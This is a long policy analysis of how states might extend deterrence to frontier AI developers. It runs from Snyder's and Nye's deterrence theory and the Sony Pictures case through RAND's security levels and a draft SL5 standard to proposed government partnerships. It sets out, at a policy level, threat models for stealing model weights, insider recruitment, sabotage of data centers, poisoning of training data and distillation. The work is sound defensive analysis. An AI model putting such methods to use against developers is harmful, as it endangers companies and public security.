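# Proposals to Extend State Deterrence to Privately Owned AI

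## Denial, punishment and the way cyber policy divides them

Deterrence is the practice of discouraging someone from an act by convincing them that the harm to them would outweigh the benefit. Governments have long used it against armies and nuclear arsenals, and more recently against hackers. They now face a new case in artificial intelligence (AI), whose most capable systems belong to a handful of companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A foreign government that wanted to catch up with these companies or hold them back could try to steal their models, sabotage their computers or bomb their buildings. A company can guard against some of this, but it can't punish a foreign government with sanctions, diplomatic pressure or air strikes.

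Researchers and officials have proposed ways to extend state deterrence to privately owned AI. Some want governments and AI developers to share the work of security. Others want governments to declare that they will treat an attack on a developer as an attack on the nation. Under a third proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), rival states would threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects. The natural comparison for all three is the current arrangement for ordinary company networks in the United States, where private owners defend their own systems and the state punishes attackers.

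### Deterrence by denial and by punishment

The American political scientist Glenn Snyder distinguished two kinds of deterrence in his 1959 monograph *Deterrence by Denial and Punishment*. Deterrence by denial discourages an attack by making it likely to fail, and deterrence by punishment discourages it by threatening to penalize the attacker afterwards. Snyder was writing about a possible Soviet invasion of Western Europe, where denial meant having the forces to stop the Soviet army from taking territory and punishment meant threatening nuclear retaliation if it tried. A heavy bicycle lock works by denial, because the thief expects to waste his time. A fine for traveling without a ticket works by punishment, because the passenger can still board but is likely to pay more than the fare.

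Snyder distinguished deterrence, which influences what an enemy intends to do, from defense, which reduces what the enemy is able to do. He conceded that the line between denial and punishment is not absolutely sharp, since an army that blocks an invasion also inflicts losses on the invader.

Aihito Yamashita, in *Glenn Snyder’s Deterrence Theory and NATO’s Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War*, compares the two by means of a formula from another political scientist, Alexander George. Deterrence is likely to succeed when the would-be attacker believes that

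p(C + R) > (1 − p)B

Here p is the probability that the defender retaliates, C the cost of the attack to the attacker, R the damage the attacker expects to suffer, and B the benefit of a successful attack. If the attacker puts p at one in five, C and R together must be more than four times B to deter the attack. If the attacker puts p at one in two, they need only exceed B. For denial, p is high because troops in the invader's path will almost certainly fight, and R is modest and fairly easy to estimate. For punishment, R is enormous and hard to estimate, but p is lower because a government may not retaliate if it fears retaliation in return.

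Joseph Nye, a political scientist at Harvard, applied denial and punishment to computer networks in *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* (2017). He added two further restraints: entanglement, where an attack would damage the attacker's own economy, and norms, where it would damage the attacker's reputation. Nye argues that punishment is harder in cyberspace than in nuclear strategy because an attacker can work through other people's servers and leave the victim unsure whom to blame. Denial does not depend on knowing the culprit, but a major military or intelligence agency, given time and effort, will probably get through most defenses. This is a problem for AI companies because such agencies are the attackers of most concern here.

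### Extended deterrence and declaratory policy

Extended deterrence is a state's threat to respond to an attack on someone other than itself, traditionally an ally. An older sister practices it when she tells the school bully that he will answer to her if he hits her brother. The difficulty is making the bully believe her. During the Cold War, Europeans asked whether the United States would really risk losing New York to defend Berlin. Nye explains that American troops in Berlin helped make the threat credible, because the Soviet Union could not seize West Berlin without killing some of them. In Afghanistan, where the American stake was smaller, the remote possibility of nuclear retaliation did not prevent the Soviet invasion of 1979.

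Extended deterrence fits an AI company imperfectly. A missile strike on the company's premises in the United States would be an attack on the country itself, even without a treaty. If a foreign intelligence service secretly copies the company's files, the company has suffered a loss, and the government must decide whether to treat that loss as its own.

Declaratory policy is what a government says publicly about which acts it will answer, and how. In 2011 the US government told adversaries that it reserved the right to answer a cyberattack by diplomatic, informational, military or economic means, not only with another cyberattack. Such a declaration is easy to issue, but its value depends on whether adversaries believe it and can tell which acts it covers.

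### What a frontier developer owns

A frontier developer is a company that builds the most capable AI models of its time. Its most portable asset is the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Training adjusts these numbers, many billions of them in a large model, until the model performs well. The weights are stored as files, and anyone who copies them has the model without having paid to train it. Copying leaves the original files in place, so the owner may not notice the theft.

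Training the weights can occupy thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months. A saboteur could delay or spoil a model by corrupting the data or repeatedly interrupting the machines, without stealing anything. The data centers used for training often belong to a different company from the one building the model. A state can attack a data center with malware or explosives, and physical strikes have already hit data centers in the Gulf.

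Much of the company's value lies in what its staff know, such as which training methods work and which expensive experiments failed and why. A foreign intelligence service can get this knowledge by recruiting or pressuring an employee, who may also be able to give it access to the model weights. Nye lists human insiders, networks and supply chains as the three main routes of cyberattack. A senior US Cyber Command officer told him that human error had played a part in almost every serious intrusion into American military networks.

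### The cyber division of labor

In cyber policy, private owners handle denial and the state handles punishment. This division developed from criminal law, government strategies and habit rather than from a single statute. It has five main elements: owners defend their own systems, state help is voluntary, only the state may retaliate, the threshold for a response depends on an attack's effects, and espionage is tolerated.

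The latest official statement of American policy is the White House's seven-page *President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America*, dated March 6, 2026. Each of its six pillars mirrors earlier government policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration's Cyber Strategy* (2026). The strategy therefore keeps the broad division of denial and punishment, although the emphasis has changed.

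Under owner defense, companies build and pay for their own protection. The Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress set up to devise a national cyber strategy, said that private entities have primary responsibility for defending their networks. Its *March 2020 CSC Report* (2020) also gave denial priority over the other parts of deterrence, which makes the quality of private security a national concern. But poor security at a firm often harms the country more than it harms the firm, as Nye points out, so a firm that considers only its own losses will spend too little on security.

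Governments can correct for this with rules. President Biden's 2023 strategy favored mandatory standards for critical infrastructure and liability for makers of insecure software. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Analyzing "President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America"* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the two strategies, finds no new regulation or liability for US companies in President Trump's strategy. The White House promises to reduce compliance burdens. In 2026, owners are still responsible for their own defense, and the government is less likely to set a standard for it.

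The government offers companies intelligence, warnings and technical advice, which they are mostly free to refuse. The Cyberspace Solarium Commission wanted more of this help, arguing that only the state has certain intelligence and legal powers. In 2026 the White House agreed that companies should not have to face foreign militaries and intelligence services alone, and it promised a closer relationship with the companies.

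The federal government may lack the capacity to deliver such help. BISI's *Trump's Cyber Strategy* (2026), an assessment from a British research institute, points to the shrinking workforce of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the main federal source of this help. It also notes delays to the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, a 2022 law meant to require critical infrastructure operators to report serious incidents. Without those reports, the agency has less information it can use to warn other companies.

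US law reserves retaliatory hacking for the government. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 makes it a federal crime to break into someone else's computer, even for a victim pursuing a thief, but exempts the authorized work of law enforcement and intelligence agencies. A company may monitor its own network, expel intruders and hire investigators, but it may not break into the intruders' computers to delete the stolen files. Members of Congress have introduced bills to give companies more room, without success. Private retaliation also carries practical risks. Attackers route their traffic through the machines of uninvolved third parties, so a company could easily hit the wrong target, and a foreign government might mistake a private counterattack for an official one.

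The White House pushes hardest on this point in its 2026 strategy, which aims to "unleash the private sector" by creating incentives for companies to identify and disrupt adversary networks. Mayer Brown's *Trump Administration Releases Cyber Strategy for America and Related Executive Order* (2026), another law firm's summary, describes this as expanded reliance on private companies in responding to threats. It is unclear whether "disrupt" means only what companies already do lawfully, such as obtaining court orders to seize internet domains that criminals use, or could also mean hacking on the government's behalf. A strategy document cannot amend a criminal statute, so the monopoly remains law unless Congress changes the 1986 act.

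Whether a cyber operation counts as an armed attack, which would permit force in self-defense, depends on its consequences rather than the tools used. In Nye's summary of the law, the operation would have to destroy property or injure or kill people. Below that level, a government can still protest, prosecute, impose sanctions or mount its own cyber operation. The Cyberspace Solarium Commission wanted the United States to use these responses more actively through what the Pentagon calls "defend forward," which means disrupting an adversary's operations at their source while staying short of armed conflict.

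No American government has published a scale that matches damage to response, partly because a precise scale would invite opponents to operate just below the next step. Without one, however, an opponent may misjudge where that step is. The White House said in 2026 that it would not confine its responses to cyberspace, and cited the bombing of Iran's nuclear facilities and the seizure of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, as proof of its resolve. The threat is more forceful than in earlier strategies, but it names no threshold, so an adversary could not tell from it what would follow the theft of a given file.

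Specialists distinguish computer network exploitation, which copies information, from computer network attack, which disrupts or destroys. Most serious intrusions are exploitation. States all spy, so they generally treat spying as something to catch and expel. In 2015, after hackers had taken millions of personnel records from a US government agency, the director of national intelligence, James Clapper, said one had to "kind of salute the Chinese" for it.

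The United States has tried to make one exception, for spying that benefits a country's companies. China long refused to recognize this category. In May 2014 the US Justice Department indicted five Chinese military officers for stealing trade secrets, and in the summer of 2015 the Obama administration signaled that it might impose sanctions. That September President Xi Jinping agreed with President Obama that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the cyber theft of intellectual property for economic advantage. Nye regards this as a real change in China's declaratory policy but leaves open how much its behavior changed. He also reports that some corporations preferred to absorb their losses because they feared reprisals.

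The Cyberspace Solarium Commission's *CSC Executive Summary* (2022) criticized this tolerance, warning that by failing to identify and punish its adversaries, the United States was signaling that stealing billions of dollars' worth of intellectual property was acceptable. The White House takes a harder tone in 2026. It promises to pursue spies and expose online espionage, calls intellectual property theft one of the greatest threats to the world's economies, and undertakes to secure the AI models on which American leadership depends. It does not say that it will treat theft as an attack. Someone who copies a frontier developer's weights destroys nothing and injures nobody, so under the existing rules the theft counts as tolerated spying, or at most falls under the exception for commercial spying.

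### The attack on Sony Pictures

The 2014 attack on the Hollywood studio Sony Pictures involved all five elements. The studio was about to release *The Interview*, a comedy about the assassination of North Korea's leader, Kim Jong Un. Hackers broke into its network, copied unreleased films, private emails and personnel records, and then ran software that wiped computers. In the following weeks they published much of what they had taken.

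Sony's own defenses failed, and the studio had to rebuild its systems. Government help came after the attack, at Sony's request. The studio called in the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) within hours, and on December 19 the bureau publicly named North Korea as the culprit.

Many technical experts did not believe officials' claim that North Korea had attacked Sony, and officials had withheld their evidence to protect how they had obtained it. The doubts eased only when a press leak suggested that American intelligence had been inside North Korean networks. The leak, Nye observes, gave away a sensitive source. The episode shows why private owners can hardly punish attackers themselves, even leaving the law aside, because Sony could see what had happened on its own machines but the most persuasive evidence of who was responsible came from a spy agency.

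The government was also responsible for retaliation. Obama promised a proportional response, and on January 2, 2015 his administration imposed sanctions on three North Korean organizations and ten individuals. The three organizations were already under American sanctions, so the new ones probably had little additional effect on them.

The threshold was vague in practice too. The hackers had damaged machines and data, which a strict reader of the destruction-of-property test could have called an armed attack. Obama called it "cyber vandalism", and Nye also places it below the level of armed attack. The government decided how to classify the attack afterwards, based on how much harm it had done and how far the government wanted to go in response. The case became a matter for the president because the hackers had wiped computers and publicly humiliated an American company. If they had only spied,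 copying the same files and leaving quietly, the precedents suggest that the government would have opened an investigation and perhaps sought an indictment.

The punishment probably did not deter North Korea. In 2018 American prosecutors charged a North Korean programmer over the Sony attack and tied the group behind it to the 2016 theft of $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank and to WannaCry, the malicious software that locked computers around the world in 2017. North Korea trades little with the rest of the world, so it has little to lose from sanctions. A country with more at stake in the world economy might have reacted differently, which is one reason to be careful about generalizing from the case.

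### Why denial and punishment depend on each other

The division of labor assigns the two tasks to different parties, yet each party's success depends on the other's. The interaction is easiest to see with a variant of George's formula. In the original, the attacker enjoys the benefit only if no retaliation follows. That suits a piece of territory, which a counterattack can win back, but a thief who has copied a model keeps the copy whatever happens next. Suppose instead that the stolen model is worth B to the attacker and that the attempt costs K. The owner's defenses stop the attempt with probability q, and a successful theft brings retaliation that costs the attacker L, with probability p. The attempt then pays only if

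(1 − q)(B − pL) > K

In an invented example, B is $1 billion and K is $10 million. If the state makes no threat, the owner's defenses must stop at least 99 percent of attempts to make theft unprofitable. If the attacker sees a 30 percent chance of retaliation that would cost him $3 billion, stopping 90 percent is enough. A credible threat thus makes the owner's task more achievable for a company, though keeping out the most capable states is still extremely demanding.

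Denial also helps punishment. A company that keeps good records of its network activity gives investigators evidence for identifying an attacker, and without attribution p is close to zero. Sound defenses also turn away the many unskilled intruders, so the government can concentrate on the few dangerous ones. The Pentagon alone reported more than 10 million attempted intrusions a day in the 2010s, and no government can investigate, let alone punish, on that scale.

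Snyder had noticed the same dependence in Europe. In Yamashita's account of his theory, a modest force on the border made nuclear retaliation more believable, because an invader would have to kill American soldiers and because the force could prevent a quick conquest that no one would later risk nuclear war to reverse. The second point applies directly to model weights, which a thief can copy once and keep for good. Snyder also warned that NATO's conventional forces would strengthen the nuclear threat only up to about 40 divisions. A larger army would begin to weaken it, because Moscow might conclude that the West was building it to avoid ever having to use the bomb.

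## What keeping a foreign state out of an AI company requires

Defenses that stop nearly every criminal from breaching an AI company may barely delay a major intelligence agency. The usual scale for comparing these attackers comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study by the American research organization RAND that drew on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies.

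### Five attackers and five security levels

RAND sorts attacks into five categories by the people, time and money behind them. It defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each of which should stop the attacks in one category.

| Level | Attacks it should stop | Assumed resources | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | A hobbyist trying well-known software flaws on many companies at once |
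| SL2 | Opportunistic attacks by professionals | One capable hacker, several weeks, up to $10,000 | A hacker who tricks an employee into giving away a password |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with access | A disgruntled researcher trying to copy the weights |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million | An agency that enters the servers through a secret software flaw and tries to send the weights out |
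| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion | A campaign combining recruited employees, compromised suppliers and secret software flaws |

RAND assumes that a top-priority operation has a million times the budget of an amateur one. Beyond that budget, it also assumes expertise years ahead of anything public, and infrastructure and access that the state has built up over decades. An agency pays once to develop a tool and can then use it against many targets. The cost of one more attempt, K in the formula for deterring theft, may therefore be far lower than the cost of the whole capability.

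The leading cyber powers can mount more than 100 standard operations a year, but they reserve their largest, top-priority operations for a handful of targets. SL4 is therefore enough for a developer only while no such state treats it as one of those targets. Even SL5 offers a weaker assurance than the other levels, because RAND defines it as a system that one could plausibly claim would stop most top-priority operations, whereas systems at the lower levels would "likely" stop most of the operations they are meant to withstand.

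The first two levels are ordinary good practice, such as installing software updates promptly and logging in with hardware keys. At SL3 the company assumes that an attacker may already be inside, so it cuts the number of people who can reach the weights and lets them work only through software that makes copying difficult. At SL4 it builds its most important protections into hardware instead of relying on software. At SL5 it disconnects the weights from every outside network, except for the copies that serve customers. RAND asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

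A company has to defend against many kinds of attack. RAND lists 38 methods in nine categories, ranging from software flaws and stolen passwords to bribery, tampered equipment and armed break-ins. Many of these are separate ways to obtain the model's weights, so excellent network security does not protect against an employee who takes bribes. States can probably use eight of the methods that criminals can't, and a company used to fighting criminals may never have planned for them.

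RAND's experts largely agreed about the lower security levels (SLs) and disagreed about the upper ones. Some thought SL3 would stop any attacker, while others thought no system would seriously hinder a top-priority operation. RAND judged SL5 "currently not possible" in 2024, so nobody could resolve the disagreement by testing an SL5 system.

Weights are also easier to guard than research methods. A company can keep these large files on a few servers, but its methods are in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applied the five levels to these methods with the help of 20 experts. The experts worried most about spying through people, including employees who accidentally reveal something at a conference or a party.

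A stolen method can be worth more than a stolen model, because the thief can use it in every later model. About every eight months between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power that language models needed to reach a given level of performance. At that rate, a rival that stole two years' worth of methods could reach the same performance with an eighth of the computing power, provided it had the engineers, data and chips to apply them.

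### What Security Level 5 adds

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) drafted a standard for the top level, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, for the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit project founded in March 2025. Security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI and a former cybersecurity director of the National Security Agency (NSA) contributed. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. The first version, from March 2026, contains 43 controls (specific security requirements) in 10 families. It covers only measures that take years to prepare, so a company would also need many other controls.

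The buildings follow the US intelligence community's rules for rooms that hold its most sensitive secrets. Walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken shell, normally without windows, and shielding keeps in the faint electromagnetic signals that computers give off. Staff leave wireless devices outside and enter through a small chamber with interlocking doors, which stops anyone from following them in.

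The internal network has no connection to the internet, and it holds the weights in isolated "Weight Enclaves", each confined to a single site. Hardware caps the rate at which data can leave an enclave, so even an undetected thief would take too long to extract the weights. For example, if the cap were 100 kilobytes a second, a thief using the entire connection would need about 230 days to copy out a 2-terabyte model.

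The cap on outgoing data works only if the weights are much larger than the results that staff legitimately need to send out. RAND's experts disagreed about it in 2024, with some calling it extremely useful and others ineffective and harmful to normal work. The cap also makes it difficult to train one model across several sites, because the sites would have to exchange large amounts of data on encrypted drives.

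The specialized chips that run the model must protect it even from the computer that houses them. Each chip receives encrypted data, decrypts it internally, and encrypts the results before sending them out. Thiergart and colleagues find that the chips now on sale do not meet this requirement. The memory protection in NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depends on the host computer's processor, and the commercial security assumptions exclude physical attacks. New security features take years to develop, so AI companies have to request them from chip makers long before they need them.

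Staff vetting has five tiers. Everyone completes a private version of the form that US officials fill in for a security clearance, and the upper two tiers also require interviews with the person and their references. Only people in the top tier may enter a secure area without an escort, and at least two authorized people must be present at all times. Critical operations on the weights also need approval from two people. Thiergart and colleagues concede that private vetting is inherently limited and may not suffice against the attackers they have in mind. A company can use only sources legally available to private employers, and laws in California and Illinois may restrict how closely it can monitor its staff.

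The developer keeps an inventory of its suppliers, holds subcontractors to the same rules, and inspects equipment for counterfeits and tampering. It places two encryption devices from different makers in sequence on each link between sites, so that a flaw in one product does not expose the traffic. Training data count as supplies too, because an attacker could plant material in them that corrupts the model. The developer must isolate outside data until it has screened them, though nobody yet knows how to reliably detect material that a sophisticated attacker has hidden.

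RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* contains a design for SL5 facilities that run trained models and use one-way data links. The design limits connectivity and keeps software fixed, which would make it hard for a company to sell access to a model. Its 43 controls would not protect a facility from a missile strike.

### Where developers stand

*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a spring 2026 essay, puts frontier developers at roughly SL3, which means they could probably keep out criminals but not states. It credits Anthropic with some progress toward SL4. The company allows only approved programs to run and limits outgoing data, though it enforces that limit through the network rather than in hardware.

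The essay does not explain how it arrives at the rating, and the lapses it lists suggest that SL3 may be too high. In March 2026 a configuration error revealed the existence of Anthropic's Mythos Preview model before the company meant to announce it. Later that month Anthropic accidentally exposed the source code of its programming tool, Claude Code. In April an unauthorized group gained access to Mythos Preview through a contractor. None of these incidents involved a reported theft of weights, but RAND lists configuration monitoring and supplier security reviews among its measures for SL2.

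Developers are unlikely to reach SL5, the top security level, soon. The SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* forecasts that, on the default path, AI will probably automate AI research before any developer reaches SL5. OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028. A stolen model would be most valuable once AI can automate AI research, because it could help the thief build the next model. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* records that the company had begun two "moonshot" research projects by April 2026, but the public version omits details that could help attackers. The omission is sensible, but it means outsiders must judge the company's security largely by its published failures.

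AI developers have been recruiting people with intelligence experience and restricting access to their offices. *OpenAI reportedly hires from the CIA as foreign spies target AI labs* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes a Financial Times investigation from November 24, 2026. According to the article, OpenAI has hired from the CIA and installed turnstiles and "tented spaces" in its offices. An FBI veteran has run its corporate security since August 2025, and its board includes Paul Nakasone, a former head of the NSA. At Meta, even senior vice-presidents need approval to enter the building where the company's Superintelligence Lab works.

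Anthropic has recruited from the US intelligence community for jobs that involve watching its own staff. Its national security advisory council includes a former deputy director of the CIA. Before its stock market listing in November 2026, the company warned investors that people had applied for jobs under false identities and that it expected more such applications. The hiring is aimed at espionage through people, which most worried the experts in Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' study. It shows that the companies take state espionage seriously, but not how well they would withstand it.

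The bleakest assessment is an older one, *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), which concluded that the Chinese state had almost certainly penetrated every American frontier developer. The Harris brothers run Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government on AI and security. Over 12 months they interviewed more than 100 people, including AI researchers, intelligence professionals and former government hackers, and toured data centers with former special forces soldiers.

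Perrigo's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* covers a report describing a sabotage attack that might cost as little as $20,000 and put a $2 billion data center out of action for six months to a year. Many replacement parts come mostly from China and were already on long back order. If the estimate is right, sabotage can cost a tiny fraction of the $1 billion that RAND allows for the most ambitious theft. RAND designed its levels around theft, so they are a poor guide to the risk of sabotage.

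Outsiders can't check much of this. Harris and Harris left most of their sources unnamed and redacted the details of the $20,000 attack. "Almost certainly" is their judgment, not a report of a known intrusion at each company. Insiders unhappy with their employer's security may also have been readier to talk. OpenAI told Perrigo that the claims appeared outdated. Harris and Harris reported some improvement over the previous year, and developers have tightened their security further since. Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, nonetheless agreed that Chinese intelligence badly outmatched American AI companies. The study is best read as evidence about early 2025, and it is stronger evidence of weak defenses than of actual thefts.

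### Why companies may not get there alone

A common argument is that companies will stop short of SL5 if left to themselves. It starts from Nye's point that a firm pays for its own security while much of the harm from a breach falls on the country. Strong security also slows research, and some of the necessary tools and intelligence are available only to governments, so a company couldn't buy full protection even if it wanted to.

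The company pays for this protection, but affordability is probably not the main obstacle. Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026. Developers also have good commercial reasons to protect their models, which are expensive to train. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both from 2023. The expense matters more because of competition. *Closing the AI Security Gap* points out that developers have used the capital they raise mainly for computing power. A company that spends some of that capital on shielded buildings has less for its next model than a rival that does not.

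The claim about public harm is sound for dangerous models, because a thief who has the weights can run the model without restrictions or monitoring and might use it for cyberattacks or to help develop a biological weapon. Suppose a theft would cost the company $1 billion and everyone else $10 billion, and a $500 million security program would make the theft 20 percentage points less likely. On average, the program would save the country as a whole $2.2 billion, but the company would turn it down because only $200 million of that would be its own savings.

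It is less clear that companies underinvest in protecting research methods. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues observe that when a generally useful method spreads, the company that invented it usually loses, but the effect on society is disputed. So the company may have more reason than the public to keep the method secret. The company also bears much of the loss from sabotage, because its own training run fails. Underinvestment is probably worst where a foreign government steals a dangerous model and does not compete for the company's customers.

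Strong security slows research. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the top two security levels to change how a company works, for instance by restricting researchers' travel and communication. Under the SL5 standard, staff could not write and run code interactively inside a Weight Enclave, because all code there must first pass testing.

A former OpenAI researcher told Harris and Harris that the company's leaders understood the risk of Chinese espionage and did not care. In his view, they expected at most a minor penalty for bad security, while better security might make them lose the race to build the most powerful AI. He called this a guess and said he had no direct knowledge of their thinking.

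A theft can also wipe out the lead a company gained by moving fast, which gives it some reason to slow down for security. That reason is weaker if its main rivals are American, because a theft by China does not put it behind them. Automation may reduce what a company gives up for security. Thiergart and colleagues expect advanced models to be worth more for doing research inside the company than for serving customers. If a model works mostly in-house, the company loses less by cutting it off from the internet.

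The argument is strongest when it concerns resources and powers that only governments have. Thiergart and colleagues point to encryption devices with the NSA's highest certification and to a program of trusted chip suppliers. A private company can use neither unless it works for the government. It also can't run government clearance checks or read classified reports about who plans to attack it. A company can hire former intelligence officers for their experience, but they lose their legal powers and access to current intelligence when they leave government.

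The SL5 standard includes commercial substitutes for several of these things but leaves open whether the substitutes are good enough. RAND expected in 2024 that SL5 would probably require help from the national security community. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a summary of Anthropic's safety policy, records the company's view that it may be unable to meet its own higher safety requirements alone. Anthropic cites RAND for this, so its view adds little independent evidence. A company also has an interest in saying it can't meet an expensive requirement alone.

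Owner defense, the first element of the cyber division of labor, can probably get a developer to Security Level 3 (SL3) and part of the way to SL4. Beyond that, the company needs things it can't buy. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach SL5, the top level, which raises the question of who would pay for the defenses and who would run them.

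## Government and AI company security partnerships

Proposals for government help range from sharing warnings about hackers to defending data centers with the armed forces. They differ mainly in how much of the defense the state takes over from the company. The party that makes the decisions is not always the one that pays. Under binding security rules, for example, the government decides what a developer must do, but the developer covers the cost.

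### What the US government has done so far

Most of the government's public work with frontier developers has been testing models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone break into a power company's network or make a biological weapon. These tests don't detect whether a foreign agency is copying a model's weights. Of the two kinds of government help, only help with security is deterrence by denial, because it makes the model harder to steal or sabotage.

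The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department, does much of the testing. In May 2026 it announced agreements to evaluate models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before their release. It had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). *After Mythos*, a May 2026 memo by Rosen and Covino for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), points out that such agreements seem to cover only models meant for release. Developers often use their most capable models internally first, and a thief would most want those models.

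*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, added a voluntary framework for further testing. Developers can give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The NSA director uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models qualify. The order expressly rules out a licensing requirement.

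The order does little for the developers' own security. It sets up a clearinghouse for finding and repairing software flaws, which should help AI companies and other users of the same software, but none of its instructions specifically covers protecting a developer's weights or buildings. Testing may add a little risk, because each agency with access to a model gives spies another target. The order tries to limit this risk by making access subject to rules on cybersecurity and insider threats.

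Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported in August that the administration was keeping the finished framework private and planned to give the details only to participating companies. Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reports critics' fear that officials may be quietly deciding who gets a head start. A columnist at Semafor agreed that the secrecy inspired little confidence but thought the government had not yet developed much of a method to keep secret.

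Secrecy is easier to justify for security than for testing, because publishing how a company guards its weights would help a thief in a way that publishing the broad rules for testing a model would not. The worry about favoritism applies to both. In security, a developer that hears early which software flaws a foreign agency is exploiting can fix them before a smaller rival knows they exist.

Official promises of help with security go back at least to July 2025, when the U.S. federal government's *2025 AI Action Plan* recommended that the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security, CAISI and the intelligence agencies work with leading developers to protect their technology from hackers and insiders. The recommendation is a single sentence and sets no deadline. The plan also calls for a center to share information about threats to AI security, and for technical standards for military and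 intelligence data centers that could resist attacks by the most capable states. Commercial developers would benefit from those standards only if they adopted them too.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) goes further than the executive order signed three days earlier. It gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the director of national intelligence and the NSA 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to secure the most advanced AI. The partnerships cover much of what a developer can't buy for itself. The agencies may share intelligence about threats, stage mock attacks, help vet staff, strengthen data centers and join in research companies could not do alone. They may also give developers the kind of technical support defense contractors receive.

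The memorandum lists distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another, among the threats. Distillation copies part of a model's ability without taking the weights. In April 2026 the White House accused China of doing this to American models on an "industrial scale", according to GovExec's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026). Physical security does not stop distillation, because the copying happens through the same service that paying customers use.

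The memorandum's 120-day deadline passed on October 3, 2026. The memorandum does not require the agencies to announce any partnerships, and it provides no funding. It is best read as giving the agencies permission and a deadline, and outsiders cannot infer from it that any developer has become harder to steal from.

Being willing to work with the government may not be enough to guarantee a company lasting security help. The memorandum tells national security agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, one of which is that no company should be able to switch off or restrict an AI system the military depends on. Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* reads this as an invitation to every AI company except Anthropic, with room for a waiver because the NSA uses Anthropic's Mythos model. Waivers last at most a year,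 and sharing threat intelligence is among the permitted reasons for one. The memorandum does not say that a company out of favor loses all security help, but such a company may have to rely on temporary waivers while foreign spies still have reason to target it.

### Voluntary help

The most modest proposals leave the company in charge of its own defense. Rosen and Covino want the NSA to extend its existing partnerships with industry to frontier developers and to the data centers that hold their weights. The agency already offers defense contractors free services, such as blocking connections to internet addresses that hackers use. For an AI company, the NSA would look for signs of intrusion and compare them with its foreign intelligence.

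The government would presumably pay for the analysis and the company for any repairs. The company would decide whether to act on a warning, but it would have to let an intelligence agency see some of what happens on its network. Foreign customers may dislike this access, since the NSA also spies on foreigners.

Such help could make theft harder without making it unprofitable. The hypothetical thief in the earlier example stands to gain $1 billion from an attempt that costs him $10 million. If warnings from the NSA raised the chance of stopping him from 50 to 80 percent, his average gain would fall from $490 million to $190 million, so he would still try. The warnings might help more with punishment, because an agency that watches an intrusion as it happens is more likely to identify the culprit.

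*Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) proposes a permanent AI Threat Fusion Center where companies and intelligence agencies would exchange secret information. Rebecca Hersman once ran the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the part of the Pentagon that deals with weapons of mass destruction. Companies would report suspicious patterns of use, dangerous prompts and answers, their models' capabilities, and evidence of foreign targeting, but would withhold proprietary information and logs that identify users. The government would tell them what it knows about the people trying to misuse AI, and the center would run classified tests of their models.

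Hersman's proposal mostly addresses misuse of AI, not theft of model weights. It would begin with biological weapons, and better intelligence about terrorists will not stop a foreign agency from stealing the weights. The part relevant to deterrence by denial is the evidence of foreign targeting. If three developers each notice odd job applications, the center could work out that one intelligence service is behind all of them.

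The state and the companies would share the center's costs and staff, and both would sit on its governing body. Companies have reasons to hesitate, especially after the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026. Hersman would bar officials from using what companies share to punish them, and would keep the center separate from law enforcement and foreign intelligence collection. She would also offer companies relief from liability, which should encourage them to report. But fear of liability is one reason companies spend money on security, so generous relief could weaken the defenses it is meant to improve.

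Companies that share information also face legal obstacles. A company that passes on findings about weapons may break export control law, even if it means to warn others, and competitors that pool information may violate antitrust law. Hersman cites a 2014 statement from the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission as a precedent for allowing carefully designed sharing, and a 2015 law on cybersecurity information as a model for protecting participating companies.

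Classified help is hard to use at companies that employ many foreigners. Hersman expects security clearances to remain slow and limited to US citizens. A small group of cleared employees might learn exactly how a foreign agency plans to break in and be unable to tell the engineer who could stop it. She proposes one-time briefings for people without a full clearance and "tear line" reports, which separate what an agency can share widely from what it must keep secret. These would work for a simple instruction, such as replacing a certain device, but less well when the engineer needs to know how the attack operates.

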